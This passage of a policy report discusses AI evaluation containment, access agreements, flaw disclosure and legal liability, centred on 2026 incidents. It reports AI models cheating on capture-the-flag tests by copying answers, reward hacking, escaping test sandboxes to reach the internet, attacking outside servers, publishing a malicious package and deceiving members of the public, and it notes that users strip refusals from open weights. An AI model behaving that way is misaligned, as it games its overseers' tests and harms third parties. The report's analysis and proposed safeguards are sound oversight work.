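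CAISI's transcripts support the same conclusion. On a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, CAISI found that GPT-5 solved challenges using answers from the internet three times and o3 did so once. It found no successful cases among the other models, including two versions of DeepSeek's R1. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 0.3% of that benchmark's logs contain a solution found by cheating. Four cases are too few to rank developers, but the two models that succeeded were among the most capable, so finding a shortcut may depend more on a model's ability than on how carefully its developer trained it.

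"Guardrails" also has two meanings here: whether a model stays within the intended scope of a task it has permission to do, and whether it refuses to help an attacker. Copying an answer key is evidence only about the first. Singer moved from the first to the second when he told Bloomberg that the missing guardrails made Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model".

The evidence on refusal is better, and it partly supports him. In their joint test in July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The American models in the comparison also tried, but only because the testers had those models' safeguards switched off.

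The same test does not support the description "very good". In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found it substantially more reliable over long sessions than the open-weight models the firm had tested before. In one part of the assessment, Kimi K3 showed skill in researching vulnerabilities but did not demonstrate a security impact.

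A model that can complete an entire simulated attack, even one time in ten, needs containment as strict as an unreleased model's. Frontier has a good point that public availability makes the behaviour more worrying, since anybody can run Kimi K3. Many more people will also test it, most of them with less experience of containment than AISI.

### What a developer gives up when it publishes the weights

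Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's interface (CTC Sentinel, 2026), so the developer can see requests, refuse them and close accounts. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people run. An article in Just Security on restricting Chinese AI points out that even a government ban cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

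However, a third party often runs the model for the user. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary workstation can hold in memory. Many users will therefore rent the model from a hosting company, which then has much of the control that the developer gave up.

| What somebody may need to do | Developer serves the model | Hosting company serves the model | Evaluator runs its own copy |
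|---|---|---|---|
| See the model's requests and outputs during a test | Developer and evaluator | Host and evaluator | Evaluator |
| Cut off the model from outside the test | Developer | Host | Nobody |
| Add misuse filters | Developer | Host | Evaluator |
| Replace a faulty version | Developer, for all users at once | Host, once a better version exists | Evaluator, if it hears of a better version |
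| Change how the original model is trained | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Document the model's known tendencies | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The developer decides what refusals to train into an open-weight model and what filtering software to publish with it, but users can undo both. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI warned that people who host such models themselves can get round the safeguards, however robust they are. Some people publish copies with the refusals removed, known as "abliterated" models. CTC Sentinel reports that a pilot test by the group Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails on them.

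A licence gives the developer some legal control in place of technical control. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. But a licence cannot stop anyone from running the model, and the developer can act on a breach only after learning of it.

A developer loses full control of a model when it publishes the weights, so most of what it can fairly be asked to do has to happen before then. It can test whether the model keeps to the scope of a task, train against the faults it finds, describe the remaining ones, and name a contact for people who find others. After publication, it can still answer messages, update its documentation and publish improved versions.

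Moonshot warned in its technical report of 27 July that more capable agents explore their environment more aggressively and may attempt "reward hacking", which means collecting the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. According to National Business Daily, Moonshot also reported that agents in early experiments with conventional containers had accidentally crashed the underlying system repeatedly. Moonshot moved its agents to small virtual machines with stronger isolation, partly so that the agents could explore freely.

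The Just Security article argues that Chinese developers neither evaluate their models rigorously nor publish extensive documentation. That seems too sweeping for this risk, because an evaluator who read Moonshot's report would have known to expect attempts at shortcuts and to use strong isolation. A general warning is still less useful than a measured rate like the ones AISI published for GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview, because an evaluator can use a rate to estimate how many such attempts to expect in a given number of runs.

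### How the US government tests Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government has since renamed it CAISSI, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence". In 2025, NIST announced that the centre had evaluated several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that they trailed American models in performance, cost and security. The centre later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the leading American models, and in the summer it tested GLM-5.2.

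All these models had public weights, so the centre did not need the developers' consent to test them. The developers therefore could not withdraw access after an unwelcome result or set conditions on what the centre published. AISI does need developers' consent to test closed models.

The joint test of Kimi K3 shows how much evaluators depend on having a model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They ran only some of their cyber evaluations, citing the specifics of the model's hosting setup, and estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. An evaluator with neither the weights nor the developer's help is in the weakest position, because it must use the model as someone else chooses to serve it.

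Testing without the developer also removes a check on the evaluator. Nobody at DeepSeek or Moonshot could have pointed out a misconfigured test before the results came out. A government may also be biased when it tests a rival country's products. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and as proof that American AI dominates. His comments don't make the measurements wrong, but they are a good reason to publish enough for the developer and others to check them. CAISI itself advises evaluators to share transcripts or, if they can't, the test configuration and review method.

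In its 2025 advice on internet access, CAISI discussed the validity of results but not harm to outsiders. It defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, and recommended limiting internet access so that models could not look up answers.

By October 2026 the government was treating the same behaviour as a safety problem. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the centre wrote with the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include technical controls, monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting that activity down, and verifying and strengthening containment before resuming. The remaining steps include coordinating with affected parties and notifying the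 government. (Whether foreign developers have any duty to report is a separate question of law.)

The voluntary practices make the "operator" responsible for responding to a control incident, and in the Kimi K3 test the operator was Frontier. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task. Copying the answer key broke an implicit limit, although the network settings allowed it. Whether it was "significant" is debatable, since no outside system was harmed. If the model had posted something on GitHub instead of only reading from it, the action would probably have been significant, and Frontier would have been responsible under the practices for containing the incident and telling the government.

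gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, reports that the practices are meant especially for models that are not yet deployed and for those with reduced safeguards. Kimi K3 was already public, and Frontier did not have to reduce anything. But an open-weight model that runs without a host's filters behaves much like a closed model in a safeguards-off test, and it will do so for as long as copies exist. It would make sense for evaluators to read "reduced safeguards" as including such models.

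The US government has not settled who is responsible for what. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

### Should the runner or the maker answer for the model?

The simplest rule would make whoever runs the model responsible for everything it does. This is attractive because the runner can close the network, watch the model and stop it, and because an affected party would know whom to approach without tracing a developer abroad. The runner's mistakes can also determine what the model does. Axios reports that Xbow, a company whose agents search clients' systems for security holes, once forgot to switch on its guardrails in a lab test. The agent hacked its way in and used stolen logins to explore the target's Slack.

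However, the runner often does not know how the model tends to behave, and may be running the test to find out. AISI misjudged Mythos 5 despite having specialist staff and a working relationship with the developer. A small firm with a downloaded model has less information. The rule would also let a developer publish a model with a fault it knew about and leave all the work of containing it to others, even though the developer gains from publication. According to Scientific American, releasing Kimi K3's weights could spread the model well beyond Moonshot's own computing capacity, which demand had already overwhelmed.

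The opposite rule, that the developer is responsible, already shapes how people talk about these incidents. Paganini mentions Felony Bench, a website that tallies the incidents and lists Moonshot alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, although Moonshot had no part in running Frontier's test. The case for this rule is that developers cannot undo the publication of weights, and they know when they publish them that users can remove the safeguards. Developers are also the only ones who can change how the original model behaves.

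The rule is hard to apply to copies, though. A developer cannot reasonably be held responsible for a version that a stranger has retrained to stop refusing requests, or for a network connection it had no way of seeing. The rule is least useful when the developer is abroad, because the developer may not reply to a complaint and a court may struggle to exercise authority over it. The rule also gives an evaluator less reason to check its own sandbox, where prevention would have been easiest in Frontier's case. How courts might assign liability depends on the law on negligence and products.

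Holding each party responsible for what it controls fits the facts best. Frontier was responsible for checking what the sandbox could reach and for monitoring the run. Whoever set the permissive default was responsible for that choice and for documenting it clearly. The benchmark's creators were responsible for leaving solutions where a model could copy them. Moonshot was responsible for how it trained the model and what it told users about the model.

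A known weakness of this approach is that a task can go undone when more than one organisation could do it. In the Irregular tests, two firms could each have checked the internet connection, and neither did. Companies with a contract can specify who does the checking, but an evaluator that downloads a model usually has no contract with its developer, and free testing software generally comes without any promise from its maker. The organisation running the test should therefore do any task that nobody has agreed to do, because it is the only one certain to be involved. If it rents the model from a host, the host should be responsible for the accounts and filters that the host controls.

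Suppose the model in the Kimi K3 test had used its access to GitHub as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, and tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's project. Frontier would be responsible for leaving the connection open and for failing to notice what the model did. Moonshot would be responsible for the model's tendency to do this if it had known about it, or could have found it by reasonable testing before publication. Such testing is feasible, since Järviniemi and colleagues measured this behaviour in 100 simulated challenges. Moonshot would not be responsible for failing to stop the run, because it had no way to do so. Frontier would still be responsible for its own part even if Moonshot was also at fault.

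### Reporting a flaw without a contract

An evaluator with no contract has no agreed contact at the developer, no deadline for a reply and no promise that the developer will not object to the test. In ordinary software security, researchers have long-established ways to report a flaw to a company privately and give it time to respond before they publish. Longpre and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that flaw reporting in AI lags far behind. They propose standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for researchers, flaw-reporting programmes at developers that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure that passes each report to everyone it may concern.

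With a closed model, one message to the developer can lead to a fix for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the old copies stay in use until the people running them switch. Hosts can act sooner by adding a filter or replacing the version they serve. An evaluator should therefore write to the main hosts and the developer at the same time, rather than wait for the developer to pass the message on. This matters even more when the developer is in another country and may not answer.

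Frontier's findings needed to reach several groups. The sandbox gap mattered to AISI, the benchmark's maintainers and other evaluators using the same settings. The finding that Kimi K3 would take the answer key mattered to Moonshot, the hosts and anyone giving the model access to a command line. Frontier says it gave AISI the details privately. Frontier's public post could reach the other evaluators. Its warning that other models would probably find the same shortcut was useful to them whichever side was right about the default.

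Testers can record a flaw in a public database without the developer's cooperation. An entry in the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2026), covers an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. It describes a scan for leaks of training text in which the model passed six of nine attempts, and it lists Moonshot as the developer and the hosting company Together AI as the deployer. Nine attempts are not much evidence about the model, but the format is good because readers can see that two companies may need to act. However, publishing an entry doesn't guarantee that either company will read it.

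To use a report on an agent, the recipient needs the relevant part of the transcript as well as the score. They also need to know exactly which version of the weights the evaluator ran, whether anyone had altered them, who hosted them, what instructions the model received and what the network allowed. Without the network settings, Moonshot could not tell whether Kimi K3 had ignored a restriction or used a connection that the sandbox permitted, and those would call for different changes in training.

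The legal protection that Longpre and colleagues recommend would help less across borders. A developer's promise not to take action against researchers binds only that developer. An evaluator using a hosted copy must also follow the host's terms, and one using downloaded weights must follow the licence. Moonshot and other developers of open-weight models could make testing easier by stating in the licence that good-faith safety testing is allowed and by giving an address for the results.

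Deciding when to disclose a flaw is harder here than in ordinary software security, where researchers usually keep it secret while the maker prepares a fix. For open weights, a short delay is worthwhile because it gives hosts time to protect their customers. A long delay achieves less, since people running their own copies will learn of the problem only when somebody makes it public. A containment flaw in testing software calls for even less delay once its maker has a fix ready, because every evaluator still using the old settings may be running a model that can escape.

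## What do access agreements say about containment and incidents?

The access agreement is the natural place to specify who checks the network, who monitors a test, and who must notify whom if a model escapes containment. Most of these contracts are private, so public information about them comes from summaries that developers and evaluators have published and documents that Reuters reporters have examined.

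Access agreements cover two kinds of work. Outside testers run the developer's model against a simulated target, and the main danger is to third parties. Embedded evaluators work in the developer's offices, with access close to an employee's, and examine how the company trains and uses its models. The main dangers in their work are to the company's trade secrets and the evaluators' independence. The published terms are mostly about containment for outside testers and publication for embedded evaluators. Very little is public about how quickly incidents must be reported.

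### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

Anthropic's practices for outside testers, published on 31 August 2026, cover cyber tests of its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. They apply in full wherever the tester uses its own sandbox, agents or testing software. Customers using filtered models such as Claude Fable 5 are exempt. Anthropic was still writing companion practices for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, which also runs without the filters.

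Anthropic sets the containment standard, and the tester does most of what it requires. The tester must seal the sandbox and run a live monitor that alerts a human and ends the exercise if a run leaves its scope. Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The standard does not add a second live monitor at Anthropic for outside tests, although Anthropic's servers handle the model's traffic.

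When a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester work out together whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope. This in effect gives Anthropic a say over each such test, which is reasonable because all the Claude incidents involved an open internet connection. It also means that a tester who wants to see how a model behaves on a live network must first persuade the model's developer.

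The practices don't require the tester to tell Anthropic about a breach, let alone set a deadline for it. They also don't cover warning affected parties or publishing results. Individual contracts may fill these gaps, but they are secret. A deadline would have done little about the incidents in Irregular's environments, because nobody noticed them at the time. A deadline matters more when somebody notices an incident during a run, as AISI did.

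Most of the obligations fall on the tester. Anthropic follows the same practices in its own tests, but it does not promise to tell testers how a new model tends to misbehave. A system card normally appears when a model is released, which is too late for someone testing it beforehand. Anthropic also describes no inspections, and no penalties for testers who don't meet their obligations, but it has leverage over them because it can withhold the next model.

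### METR's investigations of incidents

Anthropic's September agreement with METR covers an inquiry into runs that had already finished, so its important terms concern access and time. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed its employees to share confidential information. The initial agreement lasted eight weeks, and both sides had to consent to an extension. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary, but it could still end the inquiry by refusing an extension.

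Anthropic can give access only to its own files. METR would need Irregular's consent to examine that firm's network logs or interview its staff. An investigator with access only to the developer's files and staff could explain in detail why the model misbehaved without learning why the connection was open.

METR had already worked under tighter limits at OpenAI. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, describes the terms of METR and Redwood Research's August study of the Hugging Face incident. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and saw more than a thousand logs of the agents' runs. OpenAI could remove non-public information. The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They praised the access and stated that nothing relevant to their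 conclusions was missing, apart from exclusions they had identified.

The changes of emphasis and tone are harder to judge than the deletions, because a reader can see a marked deletion but not a sentence that the evaluator softened after hearing from the company. Companies do catch real errors in drafts, and METR and Redwood disclosed that they had made changes. But a right to mark redactions does not cover this kind of influence.

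### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared losing trade secrets, including to rivals if evaluators' staff moved there. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe evaluators' embedded teams at work and preventing evaluators from working at two developers at once.

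According to Radar Digital's summary, Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already works with control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new organisations while the partnership is being set up. This is a substantial exception, since most of the evaluators a growing field needs will be new.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, which include the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

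Anthropic's criteria for an independent evaluator rule out holding equity in Anthropic or depending on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. Accenture's independence is less clear. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. If much of Anthropic's share goes to Accenture, Accenture will be difficult to call financially independent. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that nobody had yet settled how to fund such work, what evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

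METR's autumn assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research is an example of the redaction terms in practice. According to Bot Mutiny, METR spent eleven weeks on site, put in the work of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. The assessment did not concern containment, but the same terms could govern a report on an incident.

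METR published its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. Readers had to take much less on trust in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In that report, METR could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

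A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the missing evidence. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. She said the information was highly sensitive commercially and could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee does not compete with Anthropic, so the refusal suggests that the company either doubted the information would stay with the committee or did not want to set a precedent.

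Evidence about a containment failure should need fewer redactions than evidence about research speed, because little of it helps a rival build a better model. The important facts are which commands the model ran, what the network allowed and whom the model reached. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run in which the model published a malicious package, so that others could build on its analysis. A right to redact "any non-public information" is therefore much broader than an incident report requires.

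### OpenAI's pilot assessments

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One gives OpenAI time to fix what an assessor finds before the assessor publishes it.

The first agreements followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The protocols also cover a secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

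Apollo Research, which studies whether models try to undermine the people overseeing them, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team is examining whether models subvert controls during training, evaluation and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Its staff will review OpenAI's own alignment tests on site to see how well the tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

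Working on site changes who is responsible for containment. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes earlier arrangements in which outside teams applied their own methods to early versions of a model. Embedded staff instead work in an environment that OpenAI provides and secures, so if a model escapes from it during an assessment, people will question OpenAI first.

The pilots are narrower than Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes them as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees. He thinks the pilots may plausibly satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. A company can thus use a looser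 public commitment to step back from a stricter one.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a right Apollo negotiated to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* had reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so far that Apollo could not reach an answer. Without this right, Apollo might have had to publish an inconclusive result without explaining why, leaving readers to assume that the tests had found nothing.

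### Government institutes and withheld access

NIST announced in August 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed memoranda giving its institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The detailed terms between the developers and the American and British institutes are private, including any on containment, incident notice and publication, but some of what the institutes received is public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company let government testers try prototypes of its safeguards before they went live. That work tested the safeguards themselves, so it reveals little about how the parties would handle a test with safeguards turned off.

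AISI's July test is the best public evidence of how a test by an outside organisation works. AISI controlled nearly all of the containment and published its own incident report. If the developers had a contractual right to approve the open internet connection, neither AISI's account nor Anthropic's suggests that they used it.

A developer's strongest protection is to refuse access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported on 10 September that Anthropic had refused to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Unnamed sources told the *Financial Times* that the refusal worried people in the British government and at AISI.

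The dates fit several motives, none established. AISI's highest-risk cyber evaluations were still paused in early September, and it did not announce its new controls until 1 October, so Anthropic may have thought the institute was not ready. AISI had also published an unflattering account of Mythos 5 five weeks earlier. Anthropic may also not have wanted to delay a release.

Whatever the reason, AISI could not insist, because it has no legal power to demand a model. Its researchers tested Mythos 5.1 in their simulated challenges and found that it rarely attacked outsiders, but the results came after release, too late to affect the decision to release it. By December, Anthropic was telling Parliament that it valued its work with AISI and looked forward to continuing it.

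Government evaluators can also face pressure from their own governments. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story based on unnamed sources, officials at CAISI, which is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer that gives such an institute sensitive findings can reasonably ask who else in government will see them.

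The table sets out the main terms as far as they are known.

| Arrangement | Who sets the containment standard | Who watches and can stop a run | Who learns of a problem, and when | Who can redact or delay publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside cyber tests of Anthropic's unreleased models | Anthropic | Tester; Anthropic can also cut off the model | The tester's staff, during the run; no deadline for telling Anthropic | Left to private contracts |
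| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic, on its own systems | Anthropic | Anthropic, before METR publishes | Anthropic can redact; METR can say that it did |
| Pilot assessors inside OpenAI | OpenAI, on its own site | OpenAI | OpenAI, with time to fix the problem before publication | OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay; Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
| AISI's cyber tests | AISI, within any conditions the developer sets | AISI; the developer can cut off the model | Terms private | Terms private |

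### When a contract stops someone giving a warning

Confidentiality terms can also keep information from people who need it to protect themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in software. It initially restricted what these partners could share about the threats they found. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reported on 18 May that Anthropic was changing this to let partners warn others who might be exposed to similar vulnerabilities.

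Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* quotes a letter to Amodei in which the US congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". The partners under these restrictions were using a model for defence rather than testing it, but an evaluator could face the same problem. For example, if a model used an unknown flaw to break into a third party's server during a test, an evaluator that had agreed to keep the model's capabilities secret could not explain the break-in to the server's owner without revealing one of them.

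There is a case for some restriction, because if a partner tells hundreds of companies about a flaw before anyone has a fix, an attacker will probably hear of it too. That risk justifies controlling how partners give warnings, but not letting the developer decide whether they give one.

### Containment and independence

A developer that controls both containment and publication can influence an evaluation without meaning to, through decisions that might each look reasonable. It can forbid the network access that would have revealed a problem in the model's behaviour, stop a run just as it starts to produce important findings, and withhold the explanation from the report as a trade secret. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

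An evaluator that controls both can seriously harm the developer. When AISI left its connection open, an Anthropic model deceived members of the public, and the headlines named Anthropic. An evaluator might also publish a way around the developer's safeguards before the developer can fix them, or let details of an unreleased model leak to a competitor.

Control over containment and control over an evaluator's conclusions are easier to separate than the recent negotiations suggest. A developer can inspect the sandbox and insist on a sealed network, a live monitor and a tested emergency stop without reading the evaluator's report or having any say in its conclusions. Most of the containment terms Anthropic published in August would reduce an honest evaluator's independence very little.

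Live monitoring is harder to arrange. A developer that watches every run also sees the evaluator's private test questions and might train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. If the evaluator runs the monitor and shares only the alerts, the questions stay private, but the developer has to trust the evaluator's monitor. One of Anthropic's own monitors got the Mythos 5 transcript wrong, so the developer needs some evidence that the evaluator's monitor works. The evaluator could provide it by testing the monitor on recordings of known incidents and showing the developer the results before the first run.

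The power to stop a run raises a similar problem. The developer must be able to cut off a model immediately when it is attacking a third party, but it can use the same power to end a test that is merely going badly for the developer. Requiring the evaluator's consent would be too slow. A better rule would let either side stop a run immediately, require that side to explain why in writing afterwards, and allow the evaluator to publish the explanation.

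### The clauses an agreement would need

The list below is the author's synthesis and draws on the incidents and terms described above. No agreement is known to contain all of it. The time limits are proposals and would apply in addition to any legal duty to report. The list covers the case where the evaluator runs the test and the developer serves the model.

1. The agreement names every organisation involved, including the environment builder and any cloud host, and assigns each part of containment to one of them. Whoever runs the test does anything left unassigned. The environment builder signs too, so that Anthropic and Irregular's misunderstanding about the internet connection would have had to come out on paper.

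2. The network is closed unless both sides have approved an exception in writing. Each exception lists the permitted sites, explains why the test needs them and expires when a more capable model arrives. AISI's July test went wrong partly because an old judgment about internet access had no expiry date.

3. Before each evaluation, someone other than the person who configured the sandbox tries to reach the internet from inside it and records the result. That person also compares the prompt with the actual network and looks up every fictional company name. These checks take minutes, and they would have caught two of the faults in Irregular's environments.

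4. The developer tells the evaluator, in confidence, how the model and its recent predecessors have misbehaved in testing, with rates where it has them. It also says how far a monitor can rely on the model's written reasoning. The evaluator tells the developer if the model does something worse.

5. A monitor checks every run against the written scope, and a named person is on duty to respond. The evaluator keeps its test questions private but sends the developer every alert about activity outside the scope.

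6. Either side can stop a run immediately, and a stopped run stays stopped until both agree that containment is working. The side that stopped it gives written reasons within two working days. A developer that wants to end the whole evaluation, rather than one run, must follow the separate terms on withdrawing access.

7. Anyone who suspects that a model has reached a system outside the test tells the other parties within one hour, by telephone if necessary, and follows up in writing within 24 hours. An hour is short, but the malicious package in the Mythos 5 incident was online for only about that long. The first message need only say what the person has seen. Nobody has to wait for an explanation of the cause.

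8. No confidentiality term prevents a party from warning an affected party or reporting to an authority. The parties agree beforehand who will normally make contact. If that organisation has not done so within 24 hours of the first message, any of the others may. Details of an unfixed flaw go only to the people who need them to protect themselves.

9. All parties keep transcripts, network logs and configuration files for at least a year, and longer if an investigation is under way. After a serious incident, an outside investigator gets access to the records and staff of every party, including the environment builder. The investigator decides when the work is finished, up to a generous limit, so no party can end it by declining an extension.

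10. The developer sees a draft report and has 30 days to correct errors, fix flaws and request redactions. It may redact only what falls into listed categories, such as details of training methods, and those categories exclude what the model did to outsiders. The evaluator can publish when the 30 days are up. It can also disclose how much the developer removed, whether the conclusions depend on it, and whether comments from the developer changed the emphasis.

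11. An agreed third party, such as a government institute, can read the unredacted report under its own duty of confidence and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The agreement names the officials who may see it. This would have given the British committee something better than a refusal, without putting Anthropic's research data before Parliament.

12. The developer may suspend access when containment has failed, and it restores access once the evaluator has met conditions that both sides wrote down in advance. If the developer refuses or narrows access for any other reason, the evaluator can say so publicly and describe what it was unable to test.

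## Who is legally answerable if a test harms a stranger?

An access agreement binds only the organisations that sign it. If a model breaks into an outside company's server or deceives an outside programmer, that company or programmer has to rely on the general law. Prosecutors can use computer-misuse statutes, and the affected party can sue for negligence or, occasionally, breach of contract. No court is known to have decided how any of these laws applies to an AI test.

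### Why the hacking statutes fit badly

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Practically any computer on the internet counts as protected. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) points out that Congress wrote these requirements for human actors, and that no court had yet said how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

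The attack by Claude Opus 4.7 illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic and Irregular meant the model to break into only a fictional company's computers. The model had accepted that the company was real, but this doesn't help a prosecutor much because, as TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* explains, the law does not recognise an AI as having a state of mind.

Some lawyers see fewer obstacles to prosecution. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* found every element of a CFAA violation in OpenAI's own announcement of the Hugging Face incident. Cohen and colleagues rely on a narrower offence, which covers intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage. They argue that it could be reckless to switch off a capable model's safeguards while leaving it any connection to outside networks. But recklessness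 in this offence applies only to the damage. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional, which would be difficult.

The cited precedents have the same gap, because in both the defendant intended the access, even if not the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who wrote a self-copying program to enter other people's computers. The program spread across university and military computers and caused damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim against a carmaker that had deliberately sent its cars a remote software update, which had unintended effects.

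A prosecutor might have more success arguing wilful blindness, a doctrine under which courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) concludes that criminal intent is hard to prove when an agent does something nobody anticipated, but that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis.

OpenAI is the most exposed on this point. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A lawsuit described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) alleges that the agents had reached the internet by 26 May. OpenAI allegedly took the compromised software offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and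 the agents attacked Hugging Face within days. However, missing these signs does not by itself show that OpenAI deliberately avoided them.

Courts must also decide who "accessed" the computer. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a Perplexity shopping agent that Amazon wanted to keep off its site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court treated the customer who gave the agent its task, not Perplexity, as the one accessing Amazon's computers. The court reached the same result under California's hacking law.

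This reasoning would favour a developer whose model someone else is running. AISI gave the agents their task in its July test, so AISI would be the user. OpenAI was both developer and user in its own test, so the reasoning would not help it. In a contractor-built test, it is unclear who the user would be, since Anthropic supplied the prompt and Irregular supplied the scenario. However, the ruling may not apply to these tests. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity's assistant could not operate independently, whereas the agents in the 2026 tests worked for hours without anyone directing them.

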